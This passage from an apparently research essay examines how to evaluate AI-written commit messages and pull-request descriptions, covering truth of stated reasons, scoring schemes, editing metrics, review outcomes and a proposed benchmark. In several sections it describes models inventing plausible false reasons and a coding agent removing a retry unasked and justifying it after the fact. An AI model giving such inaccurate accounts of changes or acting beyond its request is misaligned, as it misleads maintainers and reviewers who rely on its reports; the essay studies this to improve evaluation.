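4. Therefore, the judge's score cannot show whether the reason is true.

The score can still measure plausibility, or how well the reason fits the diff. Suppose a slow provider is the reason for 30% of changes like this one. An ideal judge would then give message C a 30% chance of being right at each company. If a test used equal numbers of commits from each company and asked whether message C or D was true, any judge with only the diff would be right half the time on average. A more capable model would do no better, because its input would still lack the information needed to choose.

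Checking whether a stated reason is plausible is still useful, because a diff can rule out some reasons even when it cannot confirm the true one. For example, fixing invoice rounding would not explain a longer timeout. But even this weaker check is difficult, since models often miss false purposes that were planted deliberately.

Existing "why" scores do not show whether a stated reason is true. This includes GPT-4's scores in the study by Zeng and colleagues, although they had a 0.78 correlation with human ratings. Xue and colleagues had raters score a message 1 if it contained a reason and 0 if it did not, so a model that invented a reason for every commit would score higher than a developer who sometimes left one out.

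### How often do similar edits have different reasons?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing its behavior. For *Why We Refactor?* (2016), Silva, Tsantalis and Valente monitored 748 Java projects for 61 days and emailed developers soon after they refactored code. From 195 replies and 27 commits in which developers had already explained their reasons, they compiled 44 reasons for 12 kinds of refactoring. Developers had 11 reasons for moving part of a function into a new function. The most common was to reuse the code elsewhere (43 cases), but they also did it to make the original easier to read (21) or to test the extracted part separately (6). *Why Developers Refactor Source Code* (2021), which drew on discussions in pull requests, lists 67 categories of motivation.

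These counts only partly support the premise, because two edits of the same kind are rarely identical line for line. For example, if a diff extracts a function and calls it from four new places, reuse is the obvious reason. The full diff rules out more possible reasons than the name of the refactoring does.

One case in Silva's study is closer to the invoice example. A developer on PyCharm, a code editor, had extracted a function because an outside server had started sending its list of courses one page at a time. Of the two researchers who classified the replies, one chose the label "avoid duplication" because the new code called the function twice, and the other chose "facilitate extension" because the function also contained the new logic for pages. They settled on both labels. A reader of the diff could see that the code now handled pages, but could learn only from the developer's reply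 that the server had recently changed.

The researchers could read the developers' own explanations, yet they independently chose equivalent labels in only 58% of cases. People who had to infer the reasons from the code would probably agree less often.

### Reasons that readers can infer

Many reasons, however, are easy to infer from the code. The reason for correcting a spelling mistake is clear without a note, and Tian and colleagues did not require one for such a change.

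The objection holds for typos, but it is weaker for a null check, a line that tests whether a value is missing before the program uses it. The immediate purpose is clear, since the program could crash without the check. But the developer may have added it because a customer hit the crash, because a code-checking tool printed a warning, or because another team's code had begun to return missing values. Someone investigating a rise in failures would act differently in each case, whereas the possible reasons for fixing a typo make no difference to any reader. A benchmark can therefore treat a reason as obvious if the plausible alternatives would not change what a reader does next.

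Few changes pass this test. Tian and colleagues studied the wording of 252 good messages, and 49 of them gave no reason. The largest group of these, 15 messages, was for refactoring, formatting and similar tidying, but Silva's results suggest that the reasons for refactoring are often not obvious. Without that group, 34 messages remain, or about 13% of the sample.

Changes that look routine can also have unexpected reasons. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to Apache Isis, a Java framework, that updated the Javassist library from version 3.18.1 to 3.19.0. The developer wrote "Bumping version of javassist to latest", and a language model given the diff wrote much the same. The linked issue was about memory errors caused by the program repeatedly creating new objects through that library. Neither the developer nor the model mentioned these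 errors. In the part of the issue reproduced in the paper, the proposed fix is to keep and reuse the objects, not to upgrade the library, so even someone who reads it has to infer how the upgrade was supposed to help.

The argument therefore applies to changes that have more than one plausible reason, when the difference between the reasons matters. *CoRaCMG* (2025), which introduces a commit-message generator, reports such changes among the generator's failures. Its examples are updates to business rules and plans to retire a feature, where the diff is not enough to infer the deeper reason.

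### What a reason consists of

A single score for "why" also combines several kinds of information. Al Safwan and Servant argued in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* that reasons are hard to understand partly because people treat them as a single piece of information. They divided reasons into 15 components, grouped under a change's objective, design, execution and evaluation.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, sampled 63 commits from the five-project dataset that Tian and colleagues had labeled. They looked for nine of these components in the commits' records, which included commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and code comments. The table shows the five components that are easiest to illustrate with the invoice change.

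| Component | Example for the invoice change | Commits with it in any record | Commits with it in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let large invoices download | 61 | 60 |
| Need | They take 20 seconds to render, and the old limit was 5 | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives | Make rendering faster | 9 | 0 |
| Selected alternative | The longer limit, chosen over faster rendering | 4 | 0 |
| Side effects | How to handle brief network faults without a retry | 2 | 0 |

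Most messages contained a goal, but only 10 of the 63 (16%) contained the need. Tian and colleagues had found some kind of "why" in about two-thirds of their messages. The samples differ, because Sun and colleagues kept only smaller changes to Java files, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Tian's "why" also includes goals, implied benefits and obvious reasons. A generator could therefore score well on that "why" by restating the goal, without explaining why the change was needed.

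Goals are also easier to recover from code than needs. In the Apache Hudi example from Xiong and colleagues, related code from elsewhere in the project helped the model recognize the new feature, but that code could not show who needed the feature.

Commit messages from the Linux kernel contain far more about reasons. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied messages for the component that ends a program when the computer runs out of memory. They chose this component because they expected its messages to be well argued. Three annotators labeled 2,234 sentences from 366 commits as decisions, supporting facts, rationale, or any combination. Rationale appeared in 98.9% of the commits.

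The labeling rules push that figure up. The annotators counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as implying a reason, so "fix invoice timeout" would have counted as giving one. When they disagreed, they kept every label that anyone had proposed. They also agreed least on rationale (a kappa of 0.60, against 0.75 for decisions), even though they calculated agreement after meeting to discuss their differences. Only 49 sentences were labeled as rationale alone, which suggests that reasons rarely come in separate sentences that a program could pick out.

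Separating supporting facts from rationale helps in checking a stated reason. One of the kernel commits gave the memory component its own limit on log messages. The supporting fact, that all parts of the kernel had shared one limit, can be checked in the old code. The rationale, that a flood of messages from elsewhere should not affect this component's output, is a judgment about what the software ought to do.

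Message C can be divided in a similar way:

- **A fact about the world:** The payment provider slowed down. The provider's response times could confirm this.
- **A link to the change:** The slowdown is why the developer raised the limit. Only a record of the developer's thinking could confirm this.

Either claim can be true without the other. The provider might have slowed down without the developer noticing, or the developer might have acted on a mistaken belief that it had. A benchmark that scores the two claims separately can show which of them the evidence supports.

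### Where to look for the reason

Issues contain the most information about the need behind a change. In the records that Sun and colleagues studied, 45% of the sentences about need were in issues, 33% in pull requests and 16% in commit messages. Discussions of alternatives were almost all in issues, pull requests and code reviews. For 29 of the 63 commits, the need did not appear in any record.

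Ren and colleagues found that giving a generator a linked issue's title and text along with the diff raised the average BLEU score by 24%, METEOR by 25% and the embedding metric SBERT by 9%. These gains don't show that the stated reasons became more accurate, because developers often take their wording from the issue, and a model with the same text will tend to use the same words. The researchers limited this effect by discarding commits whose first line was nearly the same as the issue's title. Their human raters found that the issue generally made messages more complete without making them less correct.

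When they replaced the full issue with a structured summary, similarity scores fell, by about 10% on BLEU, though raters sometimes found the messages more complete. A summary can omit details needed to judge whether a reason is right, so anyone checking reasons should have the original text.

Linked issues have two weaknesses as evidence. First, many commits have no linked issue that a researcher can use. Ren and colleagues started with 249,830 Apache commits, and 47,664 (19%) passed their filters, even though Apache projects are unusually consistent about citing issues. Second, some issues don't match the change. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request—Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026) describes an earlier study of pull requests to Transformers, a machine-learning library. About 68% of the pull requests did exactly what the linked issue asked, 16.5%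 did less, 13.4% included unrelated changes, and 2% had both faults. The invoice change would probably count as including an unrelated change, since nobody had asked to remove the retry.

Links found by a program are even less reliable. Sun and colleagues followed references between commits, issues and pull requests, then had two people check the results. Of 114 linked issues and pull requests, 41 (36%) were mainly about a different change.

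Mailing lists can supply reasons missing from the code for projects that discuss patches by email. *End-to-End Rationale Reconstruction* (2022) treats the Linux kernel's mailing list and commits as a record of decisions. One of its examples is a commit that reversed two earlier ones because of a conflict with another mechanism in the kernel. The diff of such a commit only restores the old lines, so it does not show the reason.

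### Scoring reasons against evidence

A benchmark designer with such records can require each stated reason to match a sentence in an issue, a discussion or another record. A reason without a match gets no credit, however sensible it sounds. At the first company, message D would pass and message C would fail.

Sun and colleagues spent about 83 hours labeling sentences and writing summaries for their 63 commits, or about 80 minutes per commit. Their tool, Argus, shows how a language model could shorten this work. Argus first picks out the sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, then writes a summary from them, so a person can trace the summary back to its sources. It found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only 51% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Relevant sentences made up less than a tenth of the text, so a person who read only Argus's selection would still skip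 most of the text.

The method also rejects true reasons that nobody recorded outside the explanation itself. If a developer learned about the slow provider in a phone call and mentioned it in the commit message, that explanation would fail unless the benchmark accepted the message as evidence, which would make every human reason correct by definition. A benchmark should therefore report such reasons as unsupported, not false.

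Sorting the changes beforehand by whether the diff reveals their reason avoids part of this work. People could look at each diff without its records and write down the reason they infer. If their answers agree with each other and with the record, the reason can be inferred from the diff, and a judge that has only the diff can score a stated reason. However, several people must study every change, and when a change has no record to compare with, they may agree on the wrong reason. Sorting doesn't solve the more important problem of judging reasons that can't be inferred from the diff, which are the ones readers most need.

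### Asking the author

The developer who made a change can give a reason that no record contains. Silva and colleagues got replies to 41.9% of their 465 emails, while surveys of software developers typically get 5%. They attribute the higher rate to asking about one specific change soon after the developer made it, while the memory was fresh.

Asking developers soon after a change matters for accuracy as well as for getting replies. A developer asked months later may reconstruct a sensible reason from the diff, as an outsider would. That answer would seem more authoritative because it came from the change's author, but it would be no better informed. Even a developer asked promptly may give an inaccurate reason, since few people want to tell a researcher that they removed a retry by accident.

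If researchers show message C to the developer and ask whether it is right, the developer may find it easier to accept a plausible suggestion than to correct it. It is safer to ask for the reason first and show the generated descriptions afterwards. Researchers can also compare the answer with anything the developer wrote before making the change.

The method works for recent commits, which benchmarks need anyway, but not for old ones. Silva and colleagues also had to check new refactorings by hand every working day and contacted each developer only once.

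The developer's knowledge also complicates the choice of baseline. A developer who gives the real reason for a change has an advantage that no model can match from the diff. When Li and colleagues had a model improve commit messages, it explained the reasons better if it could start from the developer's own message. Yet a judge with only the diff may prefer a model's plausible guess to the developer's true but surprising reason. A fair comparison needs both the developer, whose reasons set the upper limit, and an informed outsider with the same records as the model as human baselines. The gap between the developer and the outsider measures how much knowledge never reached the records, and the gap between the outsider and the model measures how well the model uses them.

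### One diff, two issues

The story of the two companies can also serve as a test. The designer takes a real change with its issue and writes a second issue that could equally well have led to the same diff. Someone who doesn't know which issue is real checks that the change would resolve both. The model then describes the change several times, with only the accompanying issue altered:

| Issue given with the invoice diff | Correct response |
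|---|---|
| Large invoices take 20 seconds to render | Give this as the reason for the longer timeout |
| The payment provider now takes 20 seconds to respond | Give this as the reason for the longer timeout |
| Invoice totals have rounding errors | Give no reason from this issue |
| None | Give no specific reason |

All four runs are necessary. A model that always writes the most plausible reason would pass only one of them. A model that copies a reason from whatever issue it receives would pass the first two and fail the run about rounding. A model that never gives a reason would pass only the last two.

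Copying a reason from the issue is risky. TraceMsg, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, finds the commit that fixed a given issue. It rewrites the "why" of each leading candidate commit to fit the issue, even when the two are unrelated, so one commit can have different reasons for different issues. This is harmless in TraceMsg, which uses the rewritten reasons only to rank the candidates and keeps the original messages. A commit-message generator that did the same with a wrongly linked issue would put a false reason into the project's history.

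The test can also evaluate judges. A judge given messages C and D and one of the two issues should accept only the message that matches that issue. If it gives the same verdicts for both issues, it is scoring the messages on plausibility rather than on whether they match the issue.

Paired issues can also reveal when a model has memorized a commit it may have seen in training, because it would tend to repeat the real reason even when given the invented issue. The main drawbacks are that convincing second issues take effort to write and that the setting is artificial. A pass shows that a model follows the evidence it receives, but not that real issues contain the true reason.

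### Credit for leaving the reason out

When the records contain no reason, the best description gives none, but most scoring schemes count the missing reason as a failure. If a scheme counts the messages that contain a "why", a model can raise its score by inventing a reason every time and is never penalized for a wrong one.

A penalty for wrong reasons changes this. Suppose that a correct reason earns 1 point, no reason earns 0, and a wrong one loses c points. A model whose guess has a probability p of being right can expect this score from guessing:

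expected score = p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing is better than leaving the reason out only if p, the chance that the guess is right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong guess. With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. If c = 1, the guess must have a better than 50% chance of being right, and if c = 3, better than 75%. The size of the penalty should depend on the harm. A reader may have to ask the author for a missing reason, but a false one can send a maintainer to look for a problem with a payment provider that was working normally.

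Under this scheme, a model could avoid every penalty by never giving a reason, so the benchmark should also report how often a model left out a reason that was in the material it was given. A model that had only the diff deserves credit for leaving out the reason, but the developer who removed the retry and knew why does not.

A writer can also note in the message that a reason is missing, as in "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds because large invoices take 20 seconds to render. Also removes the retry (reason not recorded)." Without the note, readers couldn't tell whether the reason was obvious or the writer didn't know it. The note prompts a reviewer to ask about the retry while the author can still answer. Such a note would be tedious on a typo fix, so a benchmark should reward it only where the reason is not obvious.

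### When an agent made the change

If a coding agent made the invoice change, there may be two kinds of reason. Someone asked for the change because large invoices were failing to download, and the request or the linked issue may include that reason. But if nobody asked for the retry to be removed, the request can't explain its removal, and perhaps no person decided on it.

The log of the agent's session is the nearest thing to an author's memory, and it can include the text the model produced before each edit. If the model wrote there that a second attempt could double a 30-second wait, a checker can cite that as a reason that existed at the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what produced the edit. It is still better than asking the model afterwards, because the model would then write a new answer from the diff and whatever remains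 of the session, and could fluently justify removing the retry even if the log contained nothing about it.

Reasons given after the fact are thus a greater problem for agents than for people, so a benchmark that includes agents' changes should save the original request, any later instructions and the session log early, and check each stated reason against them. For the invoice change, it would accept the failed downloads as the reason for the longer timeout. It would accept a reason for removing the retry only if the log contained one from before the edit. Otherwise, the correct description would be that the agent removed the retry without being asked. Companies may be unwilling to publish requests and logs because they may contain private information, which would leave outside researchers with little more than the pull request.

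## Do the descriptions help the people who use them?

A description can be true and give the right reason for a change without helping its readers. Researchers have looked for signs of usefulness in how much authors edit a generated draft before using it, how reviews turn out, and how well readers perform a task with the description. Edits and review outcomes are easy to collect by the thousand because editors and code-hosting sites already record them. Reader tasks are the only direct test, and very few researchers have tried them.

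### What authors do with a draft

A tool that drafts commit messages inside a code editor gets feedback whenever a developer keeps or changes a draft. JetBrains, which makes the Python editor PyCharm, uses edit distance to measure how much developers change drafts. This is the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the message the developer saved.

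Collecting these figures for a new model requires releasing it and waiting, so Tsvetkov and colleagues looked for a metric that would predict editing effort in advance. Eight JetBrains researchers and three doctoral students edited GPT-4's draft messages for 15 large Python commits, with instructions to make each message good enough to publish. This produced 57 edited messages. GPT-4 Turbo then extended the set to 656 pairs of drafts and edited versions, partly by imitating the experts' edits and partly by working backwards from an edited message to a possible draft.

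For each draft, the researchers calculated two numbers:

1. The editing effort, which is the average edit distance between the draft and the versions people or the model made from it.
2. The metric's score for the draft against independent references, which are the developer's original message and edited versions of other drafts for the same commit. They kept the best match.

A good similarity metric should correlate strongly and negatively with effort, since a draft that resembles a good message should need less editing. Edit distance measures difference, so it should correlate positively.

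| Metric | Spearman correlation with editing effort |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.74 |
| Edit similarity (edit distance adjusted for length) | −0.36 |
| BERTScore | −0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.26 |
| BLEU | −0.17 (not significant) |
| METEOR | 0.04 (not significant) |

Tao and colleagues had found a much higher correlation, 0.62, for the same BLEU formula, but their raters judged how closely the text resembled a reference, while the JetBrains experts decided what to cut.

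Editing shortened the generated drafts from an average of 636 characters to 282, which takes at least 354 deletions. Comparing a long draft with any other message of normal length gives a similarly large distance. The editing effort and the distance therefore both rise with the length of the draft, and the 0.74 correlation may mostly show that long drafts need shortening. Tsvetkov and colleagues offer much the same explanation and warn that the result may not hold for a less wordy model. Adjusting for length halves the correlation. Tsvetkov and colleagues don't report how well the draft's length alone would have predicted the effort, which is the obvious thing to check before adopting the metric. The sample of 656 pairs is also more artificial than it appears, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote all but 15 of the drafts.

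Another weakness of edit distance as a measure of quality is that it counts the characters changed, regardless of how serious the error is. If a model writes that the invoice timeout rose to 60 seconds, correcting it to 30 changes one character. Deleting "because the payment provider slowed down" from message C changes 41, and removing a harmless but wordy sentence could change 100.

### Do unchanged drafts show quality or indifference?

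In PyCharm's logs for one month in April and May 2024, 78% of the generated commit messages were committed unchanged. Tsvetkov and colleagues suggest that either the drafts were good enough or developers didn't consider commit messages important enough to check and edit.

The 78% of drafts left unchanged came from only 33% of the users, and the other 22% came from the remaining 67%. If those groups don't overlap, as the figures imply, the people who never edited used about seven times as many drafts each as the people who did. The 78% therefore mostly reflects a minority of heavy users, and two-thirds of the people who tried the feature changed what it wrote.

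The experts changed every draft they received, which suggests that PyCharm's users were indifferent. But the experts had been told to edit, and their drafts were about 1.8 times as long as the ones PyCharm's users saw. JetBrains doesn't store the text of users' messages, for privacy reasons, so the logs can't settle the question either.

A company with permission to read the messages could test whether developers read and approve the drafts they keep. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a false claim. If developers do read and approve them, false claims should be much rarer among kept drafts than among edited ones. If they keep drafts without reading them, about 10% of the kept drafts will contain a false claim too. The time between the draft's appearance and the commit would also help, because two seconds is too short to check 360 characters against a diff.

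Copilot for Pull Requests, which GitHub released to a limited group in March 2023, used GPT-4 to replace a marker in a pull request's description with a summary, a list of changes or a poem. In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024) examined 17,177 closed or merged requests that used the tool and found 311 (under 2%) in which someone had edited the generated text, though they had set aside many requests in which the developer asked for a new summary after adding commits.

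Developers' most common edit was to delete part of the text. One removed a sentence about improved "readability and performance" from the summary of a change that only reduced logging, and another crossed out the whole summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time". Others corrected details, such as a wrong variable name or a mention of "unused methods" that were really duplicate definitions.

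The additions are more informative than the deletions. Of the 311 requests, 136 had an added link to an issue or other document, 77 had a statement of their purpose, and 55 had information about testing. The tool couldn't have gotten most of this from the diff. A measure based only on edits to the draft would miss these additions, since a developer can leave a summary untouched and write the reason above it.

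### Why review outcomes are hard to interpret

Xiao and colleagues also compared the Copilot requests with 50,695 others from the same projects and period. Developers merged 89% of the closed requests that used Copilot and 76% of the rest. The median time from opening to closing was 12 hours with Copilot and 16 without.

Those gaps could arise even if the summaries had no effect because, as in the comparisons of agents with people, the two groups contain different changes. If authors used the generator mainly for easy changes, which maintainers merge more often anyway, the summaries would appear to raise the merge rate. Difficulty would then be a confounder, because it would affect both whether authors used the generator and whether maintainers merged the change.

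Xiao and colleagues tried to remove such effects by weighting the comparison requests to match, on average, the Copilot requests on 17 characteristics, including size, number of files, the author's experience and the project's popularity. After weighting, they estimated that Copilot cut the time to close by 19.3 hours and multiplied the odds of merging by 1.57. Odds are the chance of merging divided by the chance of not merging, so the chance of merging rose from about 84% to 89%.

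Weighting lowered the odds ratio considerably from the 2.5 given by the raw counts, so measured differences between the two groups account for much of the original gap, and unmeasured ones could account for more. Authors chose when to use the marker, and the projects were early adopters with privileged access.

The estimates are hard to use for other reasons too. The saving of 19.3 hours is longer than the median comparison request took to close, which is possible only because a few very slow requests raise the average. The time runs from opening to closing, including nights and weekends, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. The researchers matched the groups on description length, which had a median of 1,825 characters with Copilot and 343 without. This compares Copilot's summaries with unusually long human descriptions, but a team deciding whether to adopt the tool wants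 a comparison with its ordinary ones. The researchers also controlled for the number of comments and reviewers, which a good description might change.

### Which parts of a description matter?

Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, studied what descriptions contain rather than whether a person or a model wrote them. They compiled eight recommended elements from 22 guides for developers, then used Llama 3.1 70B to look for these elements in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. The data end in 2019, so people wrote almost all of these descriptions.

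The researchers excluded screenshots, which suit only visual changes, and the reason for the change, which the model identified unreliably. In a manual check of 100 descriptions, only 30% of those the model labeled as containing a reason had one, compared with an average precision of 85% across the elements. The researchers estimated the link between the other six elements and merging, controlling for factors such as the size of the change, the author's record and earlier contact between author and reviewer. They also surveyed developers, 57 of whom gave valid answers.

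| Element | Requests that had it | Odds of merging compared with requests without it | How often developers found it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | 55% | No clear difference | Most often |
| Reason for the change | Not measured | Not measured | Most often |
| Link to an issue | 45% | No clear difference | Most often |
| Explanation of the code | 55% | 1.21 times as high | Fairly often |
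| Explanation of the tests | 14% | No clear difference | Fairly often |
| Kind of feedback wanted | 16% | 1.72 times as high | Rarely |
| Order in which to read the files | 6% | No clear difference | Rarely |

The element most strongly linked to merging is one that developers rarely consider important, while the elements they value most either have no clear link to merging or were not measured. The better interpretation is that merging is the wrong outcome for judging whether a stated purpose or reason helps, rather than that developers don't know what helps them. Developers in the survey said that descriptions help them understand a change, find their way around the code and keep a record for later. A description that helps a reviewer understand a bad change should lead them to reject it.

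Even the clear links may not be caused by the description. An author who asks for a particular kind of feedback may be more engaged, or may already know the reviewers. Pirouzkhah and colleagues adjusted for some of this but acknowledge that other differences may remain. The six elements alone explained 0.6% of the variation in merge decisions, and adding the project the request belonged to raised that to 23%.

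Pull requests with a purpose, a code explanation, an issue link or a request for feedback also took longer to close, whereas Xiao and colleagues found the opposite for generated summaries. The likely reason is again the difficulty of the change, so this result doesn't show that explaining a change slows its review. Authors were more likely to write a description when the code was complex or the pull request included tests, and experienced contributors were less likely to write one.

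### Agents' requests that nobody reads

Outcomes are even less informative about coding agents' descriptions, because often no person reviews the request. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review for 61% of the 33,596 agent requests in the AIDev dataset's more popular projects. Agents alone reviewed another 23%. People helped review only about 16%, and some of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check. If someone read a description and merged the change without commenting, the record doesn't show it.

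Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the same requests by agent. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, and its requests had the highest merge rate, at 83%. The structure may not explain that rate, because the median Codex request closed 0.02 hours (a little over a minute) after it opened, compared with 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. Most of those Codex requests probably came from people who had already decided to accept the work. Watanabe and colleagues call their analysis observational, and note that the pattern may reflect simpler changes or better code.

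Who submits a request seems to affect whether it is merged more than anything in the request does. Yoshioka and colleagues fitted models with 64 features to 40,214 requests by people and agents, and the submitter's characteristics were the main predictors of merging in both groups. Agents' requests with inconsistent descriptions had a low merge rate, but the descriptions may not be the cause, since much of that low rate came from unfinished work.

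Reviewers also say they rely less on a description when an AI system wrote the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by the time they spend on them. Understanding the intent from the description ranked 3.0 on average for changes by people, close to the top, and 4.0 for changes by AI. Running the code moved up by about as much. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." These are self-reports, and reviewers in a hurry may act differently. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that relying too much on AI makes reviews shallower.

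### Experiments with readers

No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same change with a human description, a generated one or none, and compared how many faults they found. The closest is from research on automatic bug fixing, where *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people judge machine-written patches. Its tool, AutoSD, uses a language model to form hypotheses about a bug, tests them by running the program in a debugger, and presents these steps as an explanation of the patch.

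Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged whether six patches were correct, after seeing the faulty code and a failing test. A random three of the six came with AutoSD's explanation. The patches came from a set of 12, half from real projects and half for artificial bugs.

People took about the same time with an explanation as without. They were more accurate with one on seven of the 12 patches, less accurate on two, and equally accurate on three. Five of the seven gains were among the six real bugs. The gains look promising but uncertain, because roughly five people judged each patch with the explanation and five without, so one different answer changes a group's accuracy on a patch by about 20 percentage points. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

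People did worse with the explanation on two patches. On one, it made them more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On the other, the people who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. A fluent false description can mislead people in this way, although it happened on only one patch. On the two incorrect patches for real bugs, people were more accurate with the explanation, so they weren't simply approving every patch that came with one.

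Over half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, but only one of the six professionals was. The professionals found the explanations wordy and wanted them connected to the specification or the business purpose of the code, the "why" that the tool could not find by running the program.

An AutoSD explanation also differs from a pull-request description. It reports how the tool found a bug, with real values from the running program, and readers had a failing test to check it against. An ordinary description comes with less evidence, so people may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

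### How to run the missing experiment

Suppose that removing the retry from the invoice change was a mistake, and that a reviewer's job is to catch it. Researchers could show every reviewer the same diff and vary only the text above it:

| Description | What it tells the reviewer about the retry |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Message A ("Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds") | Nothing |
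| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry" | The truth |
| "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds, keeping the single retry" | A falsehood |

The outcome is the share of reviewers who report the missing retry. If fewer report it with the false description than with none, the false description has done harm that would not show up in any text-similarity score. If fewer report it with message A than with no description, then a true but incomplete description can also mislead reviewers, by suggesting that they only need to check the timeout.

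The real experiment would need longer changes, because most people can understand five lines without a description. Each change should also contain a second fault that none of the descriptions mentions. A description may help people find what it mentions while distracting them from everything else, and a single total of faults found would hide this. Some changes should have no faults, so that researchers can count false alarms. To compare writers as well as errors, the researchers would add the developer's original message, an informed person's rewrite and an unaltered generated description.

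Each reviewer should see a given change only once, with the descriptions rotated so that every version appears equally often with every change. Reviewers should not know who wrote the descriptions. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 people choose between two patches written by language models, then falsely told them that a person had written one. Some switched to that patch. Other evidence on such labels is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers were no more or less likely to accept a code revision when it had an AI label. Hiding the source avoids the issue, and researchers can study the label separately, as *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) did for code by planting faults in human-written programs and labeling some parts as the work of a fictional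 AI tool.

The reviewers should also be unfamiliar with the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 people searched for small changes that the researchers had made to programs. They found 89% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 67% in code they had never seen. They took twice as long on the unseen code as on their own. Memory explained part of the advantage, as people said they remembered the original for 59% of the changes they found in their own code. Someone who already knows the program has less to gain from a description, so testing the code's authors or their close colleagues would understate its value to later maintainers.

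Such an experiment needs many more reviews than Kang and colleagues collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance test, the number of reviews needed for each version of the description is about:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60% of reviewers catch a fault without a description and 45% catch it with a false one, reliably detecting the difference takes about 170 reviews per version. Four versions would need 680 reviews, or 85 people reviewing eight changes each. The actual number would be somewhat higher because reviews by the same person aren't independent. The AutoSD study had about 60 judgments with explanations and 60 without, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. The time such studies take is probably one reason researchers keep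 returning to ratings and preference votes, which need only a minute or two per item.

### Testing descriptions in real reviews

Companies can also run experiments during ordinary work by randomly choosing which reviewers see a generated text. Randomizing removes the confounding in the GitHub studies, because the difficulty of a change can't influence who gets the text. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested patches. When reviewers could see the patches, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code. After the team collapsed the patches by default for reviewers, the slowdown disappeared.

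The same could happen with descriptions. A long generated summary is one more thing to verify, and if it saves reviewers less time than it takes to check, it slows them down. A trial could compare the author's own text, a generated summary shown in full, and a generated summary that reviewers have to click to open. It couldn't include deliberately false descriptions, because the code goes into real products. The researchers also wouldn't know how many faults the reviewers had missed, though faults that surface months later would give a partial count.

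The descriptions need a separate test for maintainers, who read them in long lists and usually without the diff. Researchers could take old bugs whose responsible commit is already known, give participants a symptom such as "invoice downloads fail more often since March", and measure how long they take to find that commit in a list of 200. Each participant would see the list with the developers' messages, generated ones, or only file names and dates. Short descriptions might work better than detailed ones here, because participants have to scan so many of them.

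## How could these measures be combined into one benchmark?

No existing code review benchmark seems to cover all of these measures. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 60 datasets from before large language models covered the understanding of code changes, but only one of the 31 later datasets covered it as a separate task.

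The design below is a new proposal that combines methods from earlier sections, and nobody has run it. It would compare three language models with human writers on the same 275 changes.

### Choosing the changes

The designer uses only changes merged after all three models' training cutoffs and freezes each repository as it stood before the change, as Sun and colleagues do for coding agents.

The changes come from 55 projects, five from each. The projects should differ in programming language, hosting site and how strict they are about messages. Within a project, the five changes should differ in type and size, with at least one large change. This overrepresents large changes, so any overall average has to weight each size by how common it is in the projects. Results for small subgroups will be imprecise. For example, Ren and colleagues spread their 50 human-rated commits over three languages,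 leaving 16 or 17 for each, too few to compare languages.

The designer should save the description and the diff together, as they stood when the author asked for review, because later commits can distort the evaluation. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code-review tools, annotators checked each comment against the full pull request, including commits made after the comment. They could mark a correct comment as only partly accurate because the author had already fixed the fault, and the researchers had to correct such labels using the annotators' written explanations.

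Within a few days of each change, the designer asks its author whether a person wrote the original message and why they made each part of the change. If a model wrote the message, the designer replaces the change. The designer hides the answers from every other writer and uses them as evidence when judging the reasons that explanations give.

### Collecting the descriptions

Each change gets 11 descriptions:

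- The author's original message.
- A rewrite by an experienced developer who has the diff, the repository and any linked issue.
- Three descriptions from each of the three models, which receive the same material as the expert. Two have no length limit, and one can be no longer than the expert's rewrite.

That makes 3,025 descriptions. The second unlimited description reduces the effect of luck. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example of a test with right-or-wrong answers, where a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Further answers help less, and the total reduction can't exceed two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds variance. Miller advises against making a model's output less random for the test, since that changes the behavior being measured.

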